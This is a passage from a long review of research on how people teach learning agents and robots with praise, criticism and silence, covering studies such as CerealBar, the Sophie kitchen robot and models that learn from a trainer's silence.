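The short-sighted reward learner and the action-signalling learners differed mainly in how much weight they gave to past feedback. Chuang and colleagues prove that an action-signalling learner that averages its feedback is a reward learner with a discount factor of 0 and a learning rate that shrinks with experience. The successful short-sighted learner had a fixed learning rate of 0.9, so each new response almost replaced everything before it.

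Suppose the trainer has given +1 three times for stepping left on a tile and now gives −1. The dog that adds up feedback has a total of 2 for going left, and the dog that averages has 0.5. If going right still has a value of 0, both keep going left. The dog with the learning rate of 0.9 had a value of 0.999 for going left, and the −1 lowers it to 0.1 × 0.999 − 0.9, or about −0.8, so it changes direction at once.

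The result is therefore a problem for learners that never forget a label, but not for the idea that feedback is a message. The same problem arises with the rat and the chain. However, if a learner forgets quickly, a single mistaken press can undo an earlier lesson.

Chuang and colleagues also found that the order of people's feedback mattered. They shuffled each participant's responses to a given move on a given tile and used them to train simulated dogs, none of which learned the task. People had therefore changed their response to the same move as training went on, as the task required. Ho and colleagues' trainers had failed to adjust to a different *kind* of learner, but that may be harder than adjusting to a learner's progress.

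Even so, the best group succeeded with only about half of its dogs. Successful training took, on average, about 21 steps or more, compared with 11 for an optimal teacher.

### Why people might send messages

Ho and colleagues (2017) explained why it could be useful for people to treat feedback as information. One reason is that a learner can use feedback on one action to draw conclusions about others. For example, a toddler climbs onto a chair to reach a shiny knife on the kitchen counter. If his mother scolds him for climbing the chair, he can work out that she also objects to his climbing onto the counter and playing with the knife. If the scolding were only an unpleasant event, he would have no particular reason to connect it with the knife rather than the refrigerator, which is always in the kitchen too.

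Learners can also adopt the teacher's tastes. Ho and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Cooke and colleagues in which children received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. One month and three months after the rewards stopped, these children were still eating more of it than children who had only been exposed to it. If the rewarded children had eaten it just for the rewards, they should have lost interest. The evidence is limited, however, because much of the research Ho and colleagues review concerns imitation and demonstration, not praise and criticism.

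Research on punishment between people suggests the same. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Punishment*, summarise four experiments in which participants expected "costless" punishments that sent a message to work as well as costly ones, and sometimes preferred them. If punishment worked only as an incentive, a punishment that imposed no loss on the offender should have no effect. Participants also expected learning to depend on how easily the offender could infer the message. The journal version, *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (2021), describes the "costless" punishments as harmless.

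These experiments mostly concern what people expect punishment to do, and those expectations can be wrong. The same applies to a later study by Mott and Solomon (2025), which compared punishments directed at a person with punishments directed at an action. Participants predicted that recipients who mistook one type for the other would later behave according to the type they thought they had received.

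People also punish for other reasons. Szanton, Martin and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that victims are more satisfied when offenders understand why they were punished, but they also cite studies in which people punished others without communicating anything.

Even when people treat punishment as a message, they may disagree about what it means. MIT's *Learning from punishment* describes experiments in which participants judged an authority's fairness and motives, and the wrongness of an act, before and after seeing the authority punish someone. Their initial beliefs affected how much they changed their minds. Similarly, a robot that receives "bad" after a blocked meeting could infer that its step was wrong or that the person is quick to blame, depending on its prior beliefs about that person.

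The learner's beliefs about the teacher can even reverse the meaning of praise. Ho and colleagues describe research by Meyer and others in which people took praise badly and criticism well if they thought the teacher knew their ability. Praise from such a teacher can suggest low expectations. They acknowledge that their model cannot explain this, because in it feedback depends only on whether the action was correct. The third view comes closer to explaining it, since there feedback depends on what the learner usually does.

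Incentive and message are also not fully separate. Ho and colleagues point out that a biscuit can mean "correct" partly because dogs like biscuits. If the signals were arbitrary, a shock could mean "correct" just as easily. Some trainers in Thomaz and Breazeal's kitchen game used the reward button for a third purpose, to guide the agent's next action.

### How far the results extend

Ho and colleagues consistently found evidence that people use feedback as a message, but all their experiments used the same nine-tile layout. Chuang and colleagues used a different task and a different learner did best, so the ranking of learning rules may depend on what people have to teach. Both teams recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

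The participants also knew that the dogs and children were virtual. Ho and colleagues did not test how people would teach something they believed to be a robot. The learners had no goals of their own, whereas a real dog might want to play in the garden.

With real learners, teachers may change the form of their feedback. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 104 pairs of people played ten games each, one teaching the other through written messages. Teachers tended to describe what was good or bad in the game at first, then moved towards simple praise and criticism as the learner's score improved. Trainers with only a reward scale could not make that change, so they had to correct a beginner with the same signal they used to approve of an expert.

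Finally, participants in the path game only had to teach. The dog waited for their response after each move, and they never walked the path themselves. In a shared task, the trainer also has to act and may be partly responsible for a bad result. Ho and colleagues suggested studying games in which both sides teach and learn, because researchers who treat every payoff as an incentive could miss the messages that partners send each other.

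## Feedback from a teammate who is also working and learning

A person who shares a task with an agent has less attention to spare for the feedback buttons. Their feedback is also harder to interpret, because they may press "bad" after their own mistake, or after their habits change as they get used to the agent.

### Who should have given way?

Suppose the person steps right in the aisle and the robot steps left, so they block each other. Both try to fix it, but the person moves left and the robot moves right, so they are face to face again, and the person presses "bad".

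All three learning rules count this press against the robot's decision to switch sides, so after the next block the robot is more likely to stay where it is. But the person has also just seen switching fail. If they stay too, the block continues, and the next "bad" counts against staying. With one "bad" for each choice, Advise gives switching and staying even odds again. The person has reported both results accurately, but the robot still hasn't learned what to do after a block.

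The right choice for each depends on what the other does, because the robot and the person pass only if exactly one of them switches. If each switches independently with probability p, they pass with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 0 if both always switch, 0.18 if both switch 9 times in 10, and 0.5 if both switch half the time. If the robot always stays and the person switches 9 times in 10, they pass with probability 0.9.

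The pair therefore needs a rule about who gives way, and either rule would work. The person could teach one by always staying on their own side after a block, because every "bad" for staying and every "good" for switching would then teach the robot to switch. Most people would try to get past the robot instead, which makes their feedback harder to learn from.

Even after both partners have settled on a rule, some of the criticism the agent receives follows the person's mistake rather than its own. The agent has to work out which earlier action a signal refers to and who took it, a problem called *credit assignment*. Suppose both partners now keep right, but the person absent-mindedly steps left in 10% of meetings and presses "bad" whenever they block each other.

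| Robot steps the wrong way | Blocks per 100 meetings | Robot's mistake | Person's mistake | Share of "bad" presses due to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 50 | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| 10% of the time | 18 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 2% of the time | 11.6 | 1.8 | 9.8 | 84% |

As the robot improves, it receives less criticism, but a larger share of that criticism is undeserved. This matters most if the person is satisfied and has stopped pressing "good", because a robot that always steps right then receives only criticism caused by the person's own slips. If it has a Δ of 20 from earlier praise, one undeserved "bad" every ten meetings brings Δ to 0 after 200 meetings, even though the robot has made no mistakes.

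The robot can avoid this by recording which way the person stepped, as described for Advise. In other tasks the person's part is harder to observe. In *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training*, Heikkinen, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2024) studied a simulated robot, Reachy, that had to invent words for its needs. When it was hungry, thirsty or curious, it made one of three sounds, such as "paba". The person then gave it a cookie, a drink or a teddy bear. Reachy got a reward of +1 if the object met its need and −1 if it did not, and used Q-learning to choose its sounds.

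If a hungry Reachy said "paba" and got the teddy bear, its learning rule counted the −1 against "paba", even if the sound was a good choice and the person had made the mistake. The person might not have learned the sound yet, or might have misheard it. Some of the 28 participants found "bada" and "paba" too similar, and some knew which object they wanted but hit the wrong key.

Heikkinen and colleagues improved the results by having the robot, Reachy, make a different happy gesture for each need that the person met, instead of choosing its happy gestures at random. In the last 8 of 25 trials, people gave the right object about 74% or 65% of the time with distinctive gestures, depending on the robot's learning rule, and 59% or 63% with random ones. The difference between the two types of gesture was statistically significant across both learning rules. Reachy had no "good" or "bad" buttons,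 so the study is not direct evidence about praise. But it shows that a partner's errors can affect the agent's reward, and that helping the partner learn can reduce those errors.

A different problem arises when one press refers to two learners. *Learning to Cooperate with Human Evaluative Feedback and Demonstrations*, by Verma and Acar, describes a 2022 experiment in which two agents each aimed a cannon at descending spaceships. Destroying a ship took 160 hits, which one cannon could rarely manage alone. The game divided the reward according to each agent's share of the hits and reduced the total if the shares were unequal. Agents that each scored half the hits got 10 points apiece, while an 80/20 split earned them 6.4 and 1.6.

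A volunteer watched the agents and pressed a key when they appeared to be cooperating, which added 1 to their reward. Agents that received this praise during the first 60 of 150 games earned almost twice as much as agents without it, but praise during only the first 10 or 20 games made little difference. The agents could not learn from the praise which of them had done well. The praise probably helped anyway because it was for something they did together, and because the game's own reward already reflected what each agent contributed.

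Verma and Acar also made the volunteer's job easier than a teammate's. They slowed the game down, slowed it further after the first button press, and let the volunteer pause it to rest. The volunteer had no button for negative feedback, which they left to future work.

### Grading a robot while controlling it

A teammate usually can't stop working to decide what feedback to give. In *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, Mathewson and Pilarski (2017) described their study as the first of people who control a robot and give it feedback at the same time. They were interested in artificial limbs, which have more joints than a user can easily control. A limb that learned from its user could take over some of that control.

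Thirteen people used a simulated humanoid robot. Its right arm bent and straightened on a fixed schedule, and its left arm had to learn to match. Participants wore an armband that measured muscle activity in their right forearm. They flexed their wrist when the robot's right arm bent and relaxed it when the arm straightened, which gave the robot a signal for when to move. They could also press a key with their left hand to give a reward (+1) or punishment (−0.5). The software added these values to a task reward for matching the right arm.

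Each person completed three runs of about five minutes. In one they only controlled the robot, in another they only gave feedback while a program supplied the muscle signal, and in the third they did both.

The paper's abstract suggests that people gave less feedback when they also had to control the robot, but the evidence is weak. Individuals tended to press less when they did both, but the total number of presses did not differ significantly. The quality of the control signal did not differ significantly either, although it seemed to vary more. Several participants said it was hard to concentrate on both jobs. With only 13 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

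People gave feedback less often whenever the robot's right arm moved, and more often again once it was still. Mathewson and Pilarski suggest that the movement distracted people, who also had to adjust their own hand, and that people wait for a robot to settle before they judge it. Either way, the robot received the least feedback during the movement it was supposed to learn.

This did no measurable harm. The robot learned about equally well in all three conditions, including the one without human feedback. The task reward gave it a measure, at every step, of how far its arm was from the target. A robot that depended on the person's presses might have learned less well. Fewer presses can even help if some of them are wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning based Embodied Agents Modelling Human Users Through Interaction*, a companion paper from the same year, Mathewson and Pilarski simulated the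 feedback with a program, and the robot did better when this imperfect feedback was less frequent.

### A human leader and a learning follower

*Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2023) reports a much larger experiment with people who had their own work to do. It used CerealBar, a game in which two players move around a three-dimensional world and score a shared point for each set of matching cards they collect. The leader plans, collects cards and types instructions for the follower, who sees only part of the world. In this experiment a person always led and an agent always followed.

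While the agent carried out an instruction, the leader could press a positive or negative button at any time. The leader could also press a reboot button to stop an attempt that was going badly wrong. A reboot counted as negative feedback and cancelled any waiting instructions. Leaders knew that their feedback would train later versions of the agent, and since both players shared the score, they had a reason to help it improve.

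Credit assignment is easier here than in the aisle because the leader has typed what they wanted. The software can treat a press as a judgement of the agent's moves in light of that instruction, but it still has to work out which moves the leader was judging.

Suhr and Artzi counted each positive press as +1 and each negative press as −1. The reward for action i is

rᵢ = sgn Σ { fⱼ : tᵢ < uⱼ − d ≤ tᵢ₊₁ }

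Here tᵢ is the moment when the leader sees action i begin, fⱼ is the value of press j, and uⱼ is the time of that press. The constant d allows 0.2 seconds for the leader to react. After correcting for this delay, the formula adds up the values of the presses that fall between the start of one action and the start of the next, and keeps only the sign of the total.

Suppose an action begins at 10.0 seconds and the next one at 10.6. The leader presses "good" at 10.3 and 10.5, and "bad" at 10.7. Subtracting 0.2 seconds puts all three presses within the first action, which gets a total reward of +1. Without the correction, the "bad" would have counted against the second action. If the presses cancel out, or there are none, the action gets no reward and the software doesn't learn from it directly.

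This left 63.1% of actions with a reward. A leader may wait to see where the agent is heading before judging a turn, so Suhr and Artzi also spread rewards backwards. An action without a reward takes the reward of the next action that has one, if that comes within the next eight actions. For example, if the agent turns left, takes two steps and gets a "good" only for the second step, all three actions count as good.

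Unlike other rewards, a negative reward for stopping does not spread back to earlier actions, because an agent that stops too early may have done everything right until then. Suhr and Artzi also wrote rules for common mistakes in the feedback. For instance, the software ignored a leader's praise for picking up a card that didn't match the others. With the backward spread and these rules, 82.2% of actions had a reward. In a manual check of 100 instructions, the share of wrong rewards stayed at about 7%.

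### Learning from old criticism

Like TAMER, the agent maximises only the immediate reward, so it has no reason to loop for praise. But it uses the reward to change its policy directly, as COACH does, and Suhr and Artzi name both methods as inspirations. For each action a, taken in response to instruction x and observation o, the policy's parameters θ move in the direction

c × r × ∇ log π(a | x, o; θ)

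where c is the smaller of 1 and the ratio

π(a | x, o; θ now) / π(a | x, o; θ when the agent acted)

The factor c matters most for criticism. Suppose the agent had a probability of 0.4 of making a certain turn, made it, and received a "bad". If training has since reduced the probability to 0.1, c is 0.25, and the old "bad" has a quarter of the effect it would have without c. At a probability of 0.01, c is 0.025. Without c, the old "bad" would push harder against the turn as the turn became less likely, even once the agent almost never made it. The push would never end, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. Suhr and Artzi used c to stop such updates from growing out of control.

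The factor also reduces the effect of praise for an action that has become less likely. The limit of 1 prevents the opposite problem, in which praise for an action would count for more as the action became more likely.

Leaders gave feedback during the game, but the agent learned from it only between rounds. Suhr and Artzi collected a round of games, trained a new agent from scratch on all the data so far, and then released it for the next round. A leader who pressed "bad" therefore saw no effect during that game. The person and the agent adapted to each other from round to round, much more slowly than in the aisle.

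### How much of the improvement came from the people?

The first agent learned only from recorded games between pairs of people, which contained 8,790 instructions. People then played 3,368 games with the agents over 11 rounds and gave 46,573 instructions. To measure accuracy, Suhr and Artzi had other workers judge a sample of the attempts, and counted every reboot as a failure. The agents carried out 66.7% of instructions correctly in the first round and 82.1% in the last. The average score rose from 3.3 to 5.3 points. Most of the progress came in the first six rounds.

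The leaders changed too. They gave fewer instructions that involved several cards (down from 6.5% to 3.7%) and more that involved exactly one (up from 81.5% to 88.7%). They mentioned landmarks such as trees and ponds less often. They also took fewer steps per set (down from 10.0 to 8.9 by the end), while the follower took slightly more. These changes could have raised the agent's accuracy even if it had learned nothing, since an instruction about one card is easier to follow than an instruction about three.

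To measure this *user adaptation*, Suhr and Artzi brought the first agent back after the last round. For 571 more games, they randomly assigned leaders to the first or the final agent without telling them which.

| | First agent | Final agent |
|---|---|---|
| People at the start | 66.7% | Not tested |
| People after 11 rounds | 70.4% | 83.6% |

The first agent did 3.7 percentage points better than it had originally, although it had not changed. The total gain, from 66.7% to 83.6%, is 16.9 points, so the people account for about a fifth of it. The other 13.2 points are the difference between the two agents with the same group of people, which is strong evidence that the agents learned.

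The empty cell in the table leaves open whether the final agent's lead over the first would be smaller with newcomers. The leaders had spent 11 rounds getting used to increasingly capable agents, and may have learned to write instructions that suited the final one in particular. Suhr and Artzi mention new users as a subject for future study.

Few experiments on joint learning separate the agent's learning from the person's. In *Human-Robot Collaboration via Deep Reinforcement Learning of Real-World Interactions*, Tjomsland, Shafti and Faisal (2019) had a person and a robot tilt a tray together to roll a ball to a target. Each controlled one direction of tilt. The robot started with no training and learned from the task reward alone. After about 30 minutes, five of the ten participants did as well with the robot as with an experienced human partner. Tjomsland and colleagues acknowledge that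 they could not easily tell the two kinds of learning apart. Bringing back an earlier version of the robot, as Suhr and Artzi did with their agent, would have helped.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) finds the same neglect in research on people who make decisions with an AI system's help. When people saw the system's explanations but never learned whether the decisions had been right, the person and the system together tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. When people also learned the outcomes, the pair tended to do better than that, though the estimate is uncertain and there may be no difference. This feedback goes to the person, not the machine, but the result suggests that designers can encourage users to adapt as well as correct for that adaptation.

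### Did the leaders' feedback change?

As the agent improved, the share of actions that received positive feedback from the leaders rose from 44.9% to 60.3%, while the share that received negative feedback fell from 10.1% to 4.7%. If people judged each action against the agent's current ability, as the third view holds, praise should have become rarer. Cobot's most dedicated trainers, however, had given less feedback as it came to match their tastes.

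But the leaders had a financial reason to keep giving feedback. Suhr and Artzi paid experienced workers a 50% higher bonus, which they kept only if they gave feedback on more than 75% of their instructions. Leaders who have to give feedback will press "good" more often when they see fewer mistakes. Because of this pay rule, the experiment also can't show how much feedback busy people would give voluntarily.

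One kind of error, taking unnecessary steps, did not decline. The agent made it in 5.8% of the judged instructions at the start and 6.3% at the end. We might expect this if leaders praised any route that reached the right card. Of the remaining cases in which the agent missed a card, Suhr and Artzi traced more than a third to badly written instructions. A leader who pressed "bad" after one of these would have been criticising the agent for the leader's own mistake, as in the aisle.

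### Five versions of the agent

In a second experiment, Suhr and Artzi compared five versions of the agent, with 200 games per version in each round. Each worker played with all five versions in a different random order. Four versions started from the same agent, which was 70.6% accurate.

| Version | What was different | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same method as in the first experiment | 80.3% in round 3 and 81.0% in round 4 |
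| No backward spread | Only actions with their own presses got a reward | 78.1% in round 3, then caught up |
| No negative feedback | Software discarded all "bad" presses and reboots | 76.8% in round 4 |
| Less initial training | About a quarter of the recorded human games | Rose from 34.8% to 64.2% in five rounds |
| No feedback | Added new games between two people instead | About as good as the standard version over three rounds |

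The backward spread sped up learning a little but made no lasting difference. This is reassuring, since a rough guess about which of the agent's own moves a press refers to was good enough. The comparison doesn't test credit assignment between partners, because both methods assign every press to the agent.

The fourth version shows that feedback can improve a poor agent, but the teammate has to put up with its poor play first. Leaders rated only 2% of their first-round games with this agent positively. The last version suggests that presses collected during play can be about as useful as new, more expensive recordings of people playing together.

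Discarding criticism slowed learning. The difference appeared around the third round and reached 4.2 percentage points in the fourth. Leaders also gave this version less praise and more criticism, and rebooted it more often. However, they could still press the negative button, and nobody told them that the software would ignore it. The result shows that the negative presses contained useful information, but not how well an agent would learn from people who could only praise. Such people might praise more selectively, for example by withholding praise from a mediocre move they would otherwise have criticised. Suhr and Artzi left that comparison to future work.

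### Swapping jobs instead of pressing buttons

Human teams often learn to work together by *cross-training*, in which members swap jobs for a while. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, tested whether this would teach a robot better than reward and punishment. The person placed screws in three positions, and the robot drilled them. Some people preferred to place all the screws first, while others wanted the robot to drill each one straight away.

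The 36 participants first described how they wanted to do the task, and Nikolaidis and Shah deliberately started the robot with a different plan. Half the experiment used cross-training in a virtual workshop, which alternated between two phases:

1. In the forward phase, the person placed screws and the robot drilled. The robot counted what the person did in each situation, and used the counts to estimate what they would do next.
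2. In the rotation phase, the person drilled and the robot placed the screws. Whenever the person drilled in a certain situation, or chose to wait, the robot raised its reward for doing the same there.

The robot then used these rewards and its forecast of the person's actions to calculate the best plan for its own job. In the other group, people always placed the screws and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. The robot learned from the ratings using Sarsa, an algorithm closely related to Q-learning, with a discount factor of 0.9.

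After training, 96% of the cross-trained robots' drilling actions matched what their partners wanted, compared with 75% in the rating group. People then did the task with a real industrial robot, and Nikolaidis and Shah compared the 20 participants who wanted to place the next screw while the robot was drilling the last one. After cross-training, the person and the robot moved at the same time for 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 3.2 seconds in the rating group. People also spent less time waiting for the robot (7.2 seconds instead of 10.2). Across the whole experiment, people trusted the robot more after cross-training. *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training* (Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues, 2015) is a longer account that reports the same advantages.

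The result is good evidence for swapping jobs, but weaker evidence against evaluative feedback. Cross-trained robots received demonstrations, which show the right action directly, whereas a rating of "bad" only rules one action out. They also had a forecast of what their partner would do, which the Sarsa robots lacked. The ratings went to a learner that adds up future reward, and such learners often go wrong with human feedback. An action-signalling learner or COACH might have done better with the same ratings.

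One weakness of role-swapping is that people may not do what they demonstrated. In a simulation based on recordings of people doing a collaborative task, *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2014) compared cross-training with a newer method. The two did about equally well when people repeated the actions they had demonstrated, but cross-training did worse than the newer method as people deviated from them. A person who can still press "bad" during the task could at least tell the robot that something had changed.

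### Recent systems mostly learn about partners in advance

Research on human-AI teamwork in 2025 and 2026 has rarely followed up on Suhr and Artzi's experiment. In most of this research, the agent trains with a variety of simulated partners before it meets a person. It may then adapt to the person by watching what they do, without receiving praise or criticism.

Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (*NestRL*, 2026) point out that the simulated partners are usually static, whereas people adapt. They warn that when both sides adapt, the team may oscillate or drift without settling on a shared way of working, like the pair in the aisle when both keep switching. Training two adaptive agents together does not solve the problem, because they often develop habits that nobody else can follow. Biswas and colleagues also cite a 2022 proof by Loftin and Oliehoek that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation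 with every possible adaptive partner.

Their solution is to train in stages. In the aisle example, the designer would first write some simple robots, such as one that always steps left and one that always steps right. The designer would then train simulated people to adapt to whichever of these robots they meet. Finally, the real robot would train with those simulated people, whose policies no longer change between games but still let them adapt to a partner. The robot can learn to hold its side until the person adapts, or to wait and see what the person does. Either habit could break the cycle of switching together.

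Biswas and colleagues tested the method in a cooking game in which two players must agree on one of three recipes without talking. It outperformed the comparison methods both with new simulated partners and with 25 human participants. The agents also learned when to wait and when to take the lead. But the participants had no button for telling the agent that it had chosen badly.

Other recent projects use human judgements to measure teamwork rather than to train the agent as it works. *RealCLI* (2026), a test for agents that carry out tasks through typed commands, uses scripted messages in place of a live user. *Kolab* (2026) includes a test in which a model predicts, from a video of a person working with an agent, how satisfied the person was on a scale from 1 to 5.

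People who give live feedback in studies usually have nothing else to do. The trainers in GUIDE and CREW watched the agent work alone and gave feedback. *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) describes research on learning from feedback as focused mainly on single-agent tasks, with relatively little on physical activities that people and robots do together. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate a robot while they sorted crates in virtual reality, but the robot did not learn from the ratings.

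*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (November 2026) still lists two-way learning between people and agents as an open challenge. It notes that a person's feedback may concern one action, the agent's mistaken guess about their goal, a general preference or how much help they want, and that an agent should distinguish between these. It also calls for researchers to measure how both the person and the agent change, including whether people keep what they have learned once the agent is gone.

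## Whether praise, criticism and silence carry equal information

Most of the learning rules described so far score "good" as +1 and "bad" as −1, and ignore silence. People may not use the buttons that way. If the person in the aisle presses "good" partly out of kindness but "bad" only when something has clearly gone wrong, one "bad" should count for more than one "good". If they press only when something goes wrong, twenty silent passes suggest that the robot is doing well, and a robot that ignores silence can't learn from them.

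### Eighteen people and a virtual cook

Early evidence that people use praise and criticism differently comes from the kitchen game mentioned earlier. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. The robot, which learned by Q-learning, had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, carried a 1-point penalty and ended the attempt.

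At any moment the trainer could drag the mouse up or down to send a number between −1 and +1. They could click on an object first to show that the message was about it. The software recorded the object but learned from all the messages in the same way. People trained the robot for as long as they felt necessary, and their pay depended on how much of the task it could then do alone. All but one succeeded.

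On average, 69.8% of the signals were positive. Most trainers favoured praise from the start, when the robot was still performing badly. This counts against Thomaz and colleagues' initial explanation that the robot earned more praise as its cooking improved.

Some of this praise was a hint about what to do next rather than a response to something the robot had done. The instructions described the signals as feedback, yet 8 people gave fewer than half of their object-specific signals to the object the robot had used last. The clearest case was praise for an empty bowl or tray still on the shelf, which 15 of the 18 people gave. Leaving the object there achieves nothing, so the praise could only be a hint to use it next.

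Q-learning treats a hint as feedback on the last action. If the robot has just put the flour back on the shelf by mistake and the trainer praises the bowl to point out what to pick up, the software credits the praise to putting back the flour. Hints may also account for part of the surplus of praise, because someone who wants to draw attention to the bowl will naturally use the positive signal.

Trainers gave more feedback as the session went on. They averaged 0.77 signals per action, and by the third quarter many were giving about one per action. Thomaz and colleagues had expected a decline, as in the Cobot experiment. In interviews, participants said they gave more feedback because they came to realise it was helping, even when the robot showed no immediate response. The two results are compatible, because kitchen trainers could stop once they thought the robot was ready, whereas the Cobot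 experiment ran for months.

### Why people praise more than they criticise

Thomaz and colleagues offered two explanations for the surplus of praise. The first is that people may have treated the robot as a pupil who needed encouragement, and several said they believed it would learn better from positive feedback. The second is that criticism seemed to have no effect. After a "bad", a Q-learning agent lowers its estimate of that action's value, but the change may not show until the agent meets the same situation again. A trainer could easily conclude that the robot was ignoring criticism and stop giving it.

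A later version of the game gave people a separate way to motivate the robot. According to MacQuarrie's (2012) summary of the experiment, the amounts of praise and criticism then evened out. This supports the first explanation, and Cederborg and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that people use ordinary feedback less for encouragement when they have a separate channel for it. Knox and Stone's maze experiment fits the second explanation, since one trainer reported that only punishment worked. People may simply favour whichever signal seems to have an effect.

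Sympathy could also lead people to give more praise. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy. Half the recordings showed clear failures. People gave on average 1.71 positive presses for every negative one when the robot had a plain face, and 2.65 when it had a cute face with large eyes. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.061), and the sample was small.

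Good performance can't fully explain the surplus of praise in this experiment, because half of the attempts failed. But the ratio doesn't show that people praised the failures themselves, since they could press as often as they liked during a recording, and a failed attempt may include some good moves.

Eggers and colleagues also tried to correct for excess praise. Their version of TAMER checks the trainer's feedback against the task reward and randomly turns some praise into criticism if the trainer praises too many poor actions. In a small grid game with biased feedback, this version earned more reward than ordinary TAMER. However, it needs a task reward to check the trainer against, and its random changes can also turn accurate praise into criticism.

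### Criticism as an instruction to go back

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal argue in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* (2007) that negative feedback is about both the past and what the person wants to happen next. If a trainer criticises a robot for picking up eggs, the trainer probably wants it to put them down again, but ordinary Q-learning only makes the robot less likely to pick them up next time.

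Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, describes a version of the kitchen robot that acts on this idea. After each action, the robot does the following:

1. It updates its Q estimate in the usual way.
2. If the trainer's signal was below −0.25 and the action is reversible, it reverses the action. It puts down what it picked up, picks up what it put down, or turns back.
3. Otherwise, it chooses its next action at random, giving more weight to actions with higher Q estimates.

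Using one object on another, such as adding eggs to the bowl, is not reversible. Positive feedback does not immediately affect the robot's next action.

Thomaz had 97 people train the robot online, some with this undo response and some without it.

| Average per training session | Without undo | With undo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 6.94 | 4.37 | −37% |
| Failed attempts before the first success | 6.40 | 3.87 | −40% |
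| Actions before the first success | 208.9 | 164.9 | −21% |
| Different states visited | 48.3 | 42.0 | −13% |
| Total actions | 255.7 | 224.2 | −12% |

All the differences except the one in total actions were statistically significant. Thomaz used one-sided tests, which make significance easier to reach, but the same four differences would also be significant in two-sided tests.

The reduction in failures is the most useful result, because a real robot can damage itself or its surroundings while it learns. The experiment supports the undo rule more strongly than the theory behind it. Going back after a mistake keeps the robot near states the trainer approves of, which could help even if the trainer didn't mean "go back". None of these measures counts how often people criticised the robot, so they also don't test whether people had stopped criticising it because criticism seemed to have no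 effect.

Thomaz also describes a physical robot, Leonardo, that responds to criticism by asking for help. After carrying out a task it has learned, such as switching on a set of buttons, Leonardo leans forward and waits for feedback. If the teacher says "good", it becomes more confident in its current guess about the goal. If the teacher says "no", it relies on the teacher to lead it through the remaining steps and learns from the corrected result. This works when the robot has stopped too early and a teacher is free to help, but undoing works better when the robot has taken a wrong action and can try again by itself.

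A robot in the aisle should be careful with the undo rule, because if it switches back after a "bad" just as the person also switches sides, they will block each other again. This problem couldn't arise in the kitchen, where there was nobody else to move in response.

People sometimes criticise an action before it happens, for example when a child is about to do something dangerous. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (2012) describes an extension of TAMER that learns from such warnings and was tested on a humanoid robot called Nexi. If the robot shows what it intends to do, a person can teach it to avoid an accident without letting the accident happen.

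### How to learn from silence

Loftin and several of the COACH researchers worked out when silence is informative. They introduced their approach in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014). *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) gives the fullest account.

Their model describes a trainer with three probabilities:

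- ε is the probability that the trainer misjudges whether an action was right.
- μ₊ is the probability that they withhold praise when they think the action was right.
- μ₋ is the probability that they withhold criticism when they think it was wrong.

A trainer can be silent after a correct action either because they recognised it and withheld praise, or because they misjudged it and withheld criticism. The probabilities of silence are therefore

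P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

Suppose the person in the aisle misjudges 10% of the robot's steps, withholds praise 80% of the time and withholds criticism 10% of the time.

| Response | After a correct step | After a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| "Bad" | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Silence | 0.73 | 0.17 |

Silence from this person is about 4.3 times as likely after a correct step as after a wrong one, and a "good" is 9 times as likely. The robot combines several responses by multiplying these ratios, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms. On the logarithmic scale, each silence provides about two-thirds as much evidence as a "good".

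If the person instead withholds praise 10% of the time and criticism 80%, silence is 4.3 times as likely after a *wrong* step as after a right one. If they withhold both equally often, the robot learns nothing from silence. A busy teammate comes close to this. Someone who withholds 95% of their praise and 90% of their criticism would have to stay silent about fifty times to provide as much evidence as one "good".

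Explicit praise and criticism are still symmetric in this model. When ε is 0.1, a "good" is always 9 times as likely after a right step as after a wrong one, and the reverse holds for a "bad". But they can differ in how much they help the agent choose. Suppose exactly one of four possible actions is right, and the agent doesn't know which. A "good" raises the probability that the chosen action is right from 25% to 75%. A "bad" lowers it to about 4%, but raises the probability for each of the other three only to 32%. With two possible actions, praise and criticism help equally.

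The designer rarely knows a trainer's habits in advance, so Loftin and colleagues wrote a version that infers them. For each situation, it chooses the action a with the highest score:

score(a) = α(n₊ − n₋) + βn₀

Here n₊, n₋ and n₀ count how often the action has received praise, criticism and silence. The first part is the same count, Δ, that Advise uses. The number α depends on how often trainers make mistakes, and β measures what this trainer's silence usually means. The algorithm estimates β from situations where earlier presses have already shown which action is right. β is positive if silence there mostly followed right actions and negative if it mostly followed wrong ones. The algorithm then recalculates the best actions and repeats both steps until those actions stop changing.

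### What trainers' silence usually means

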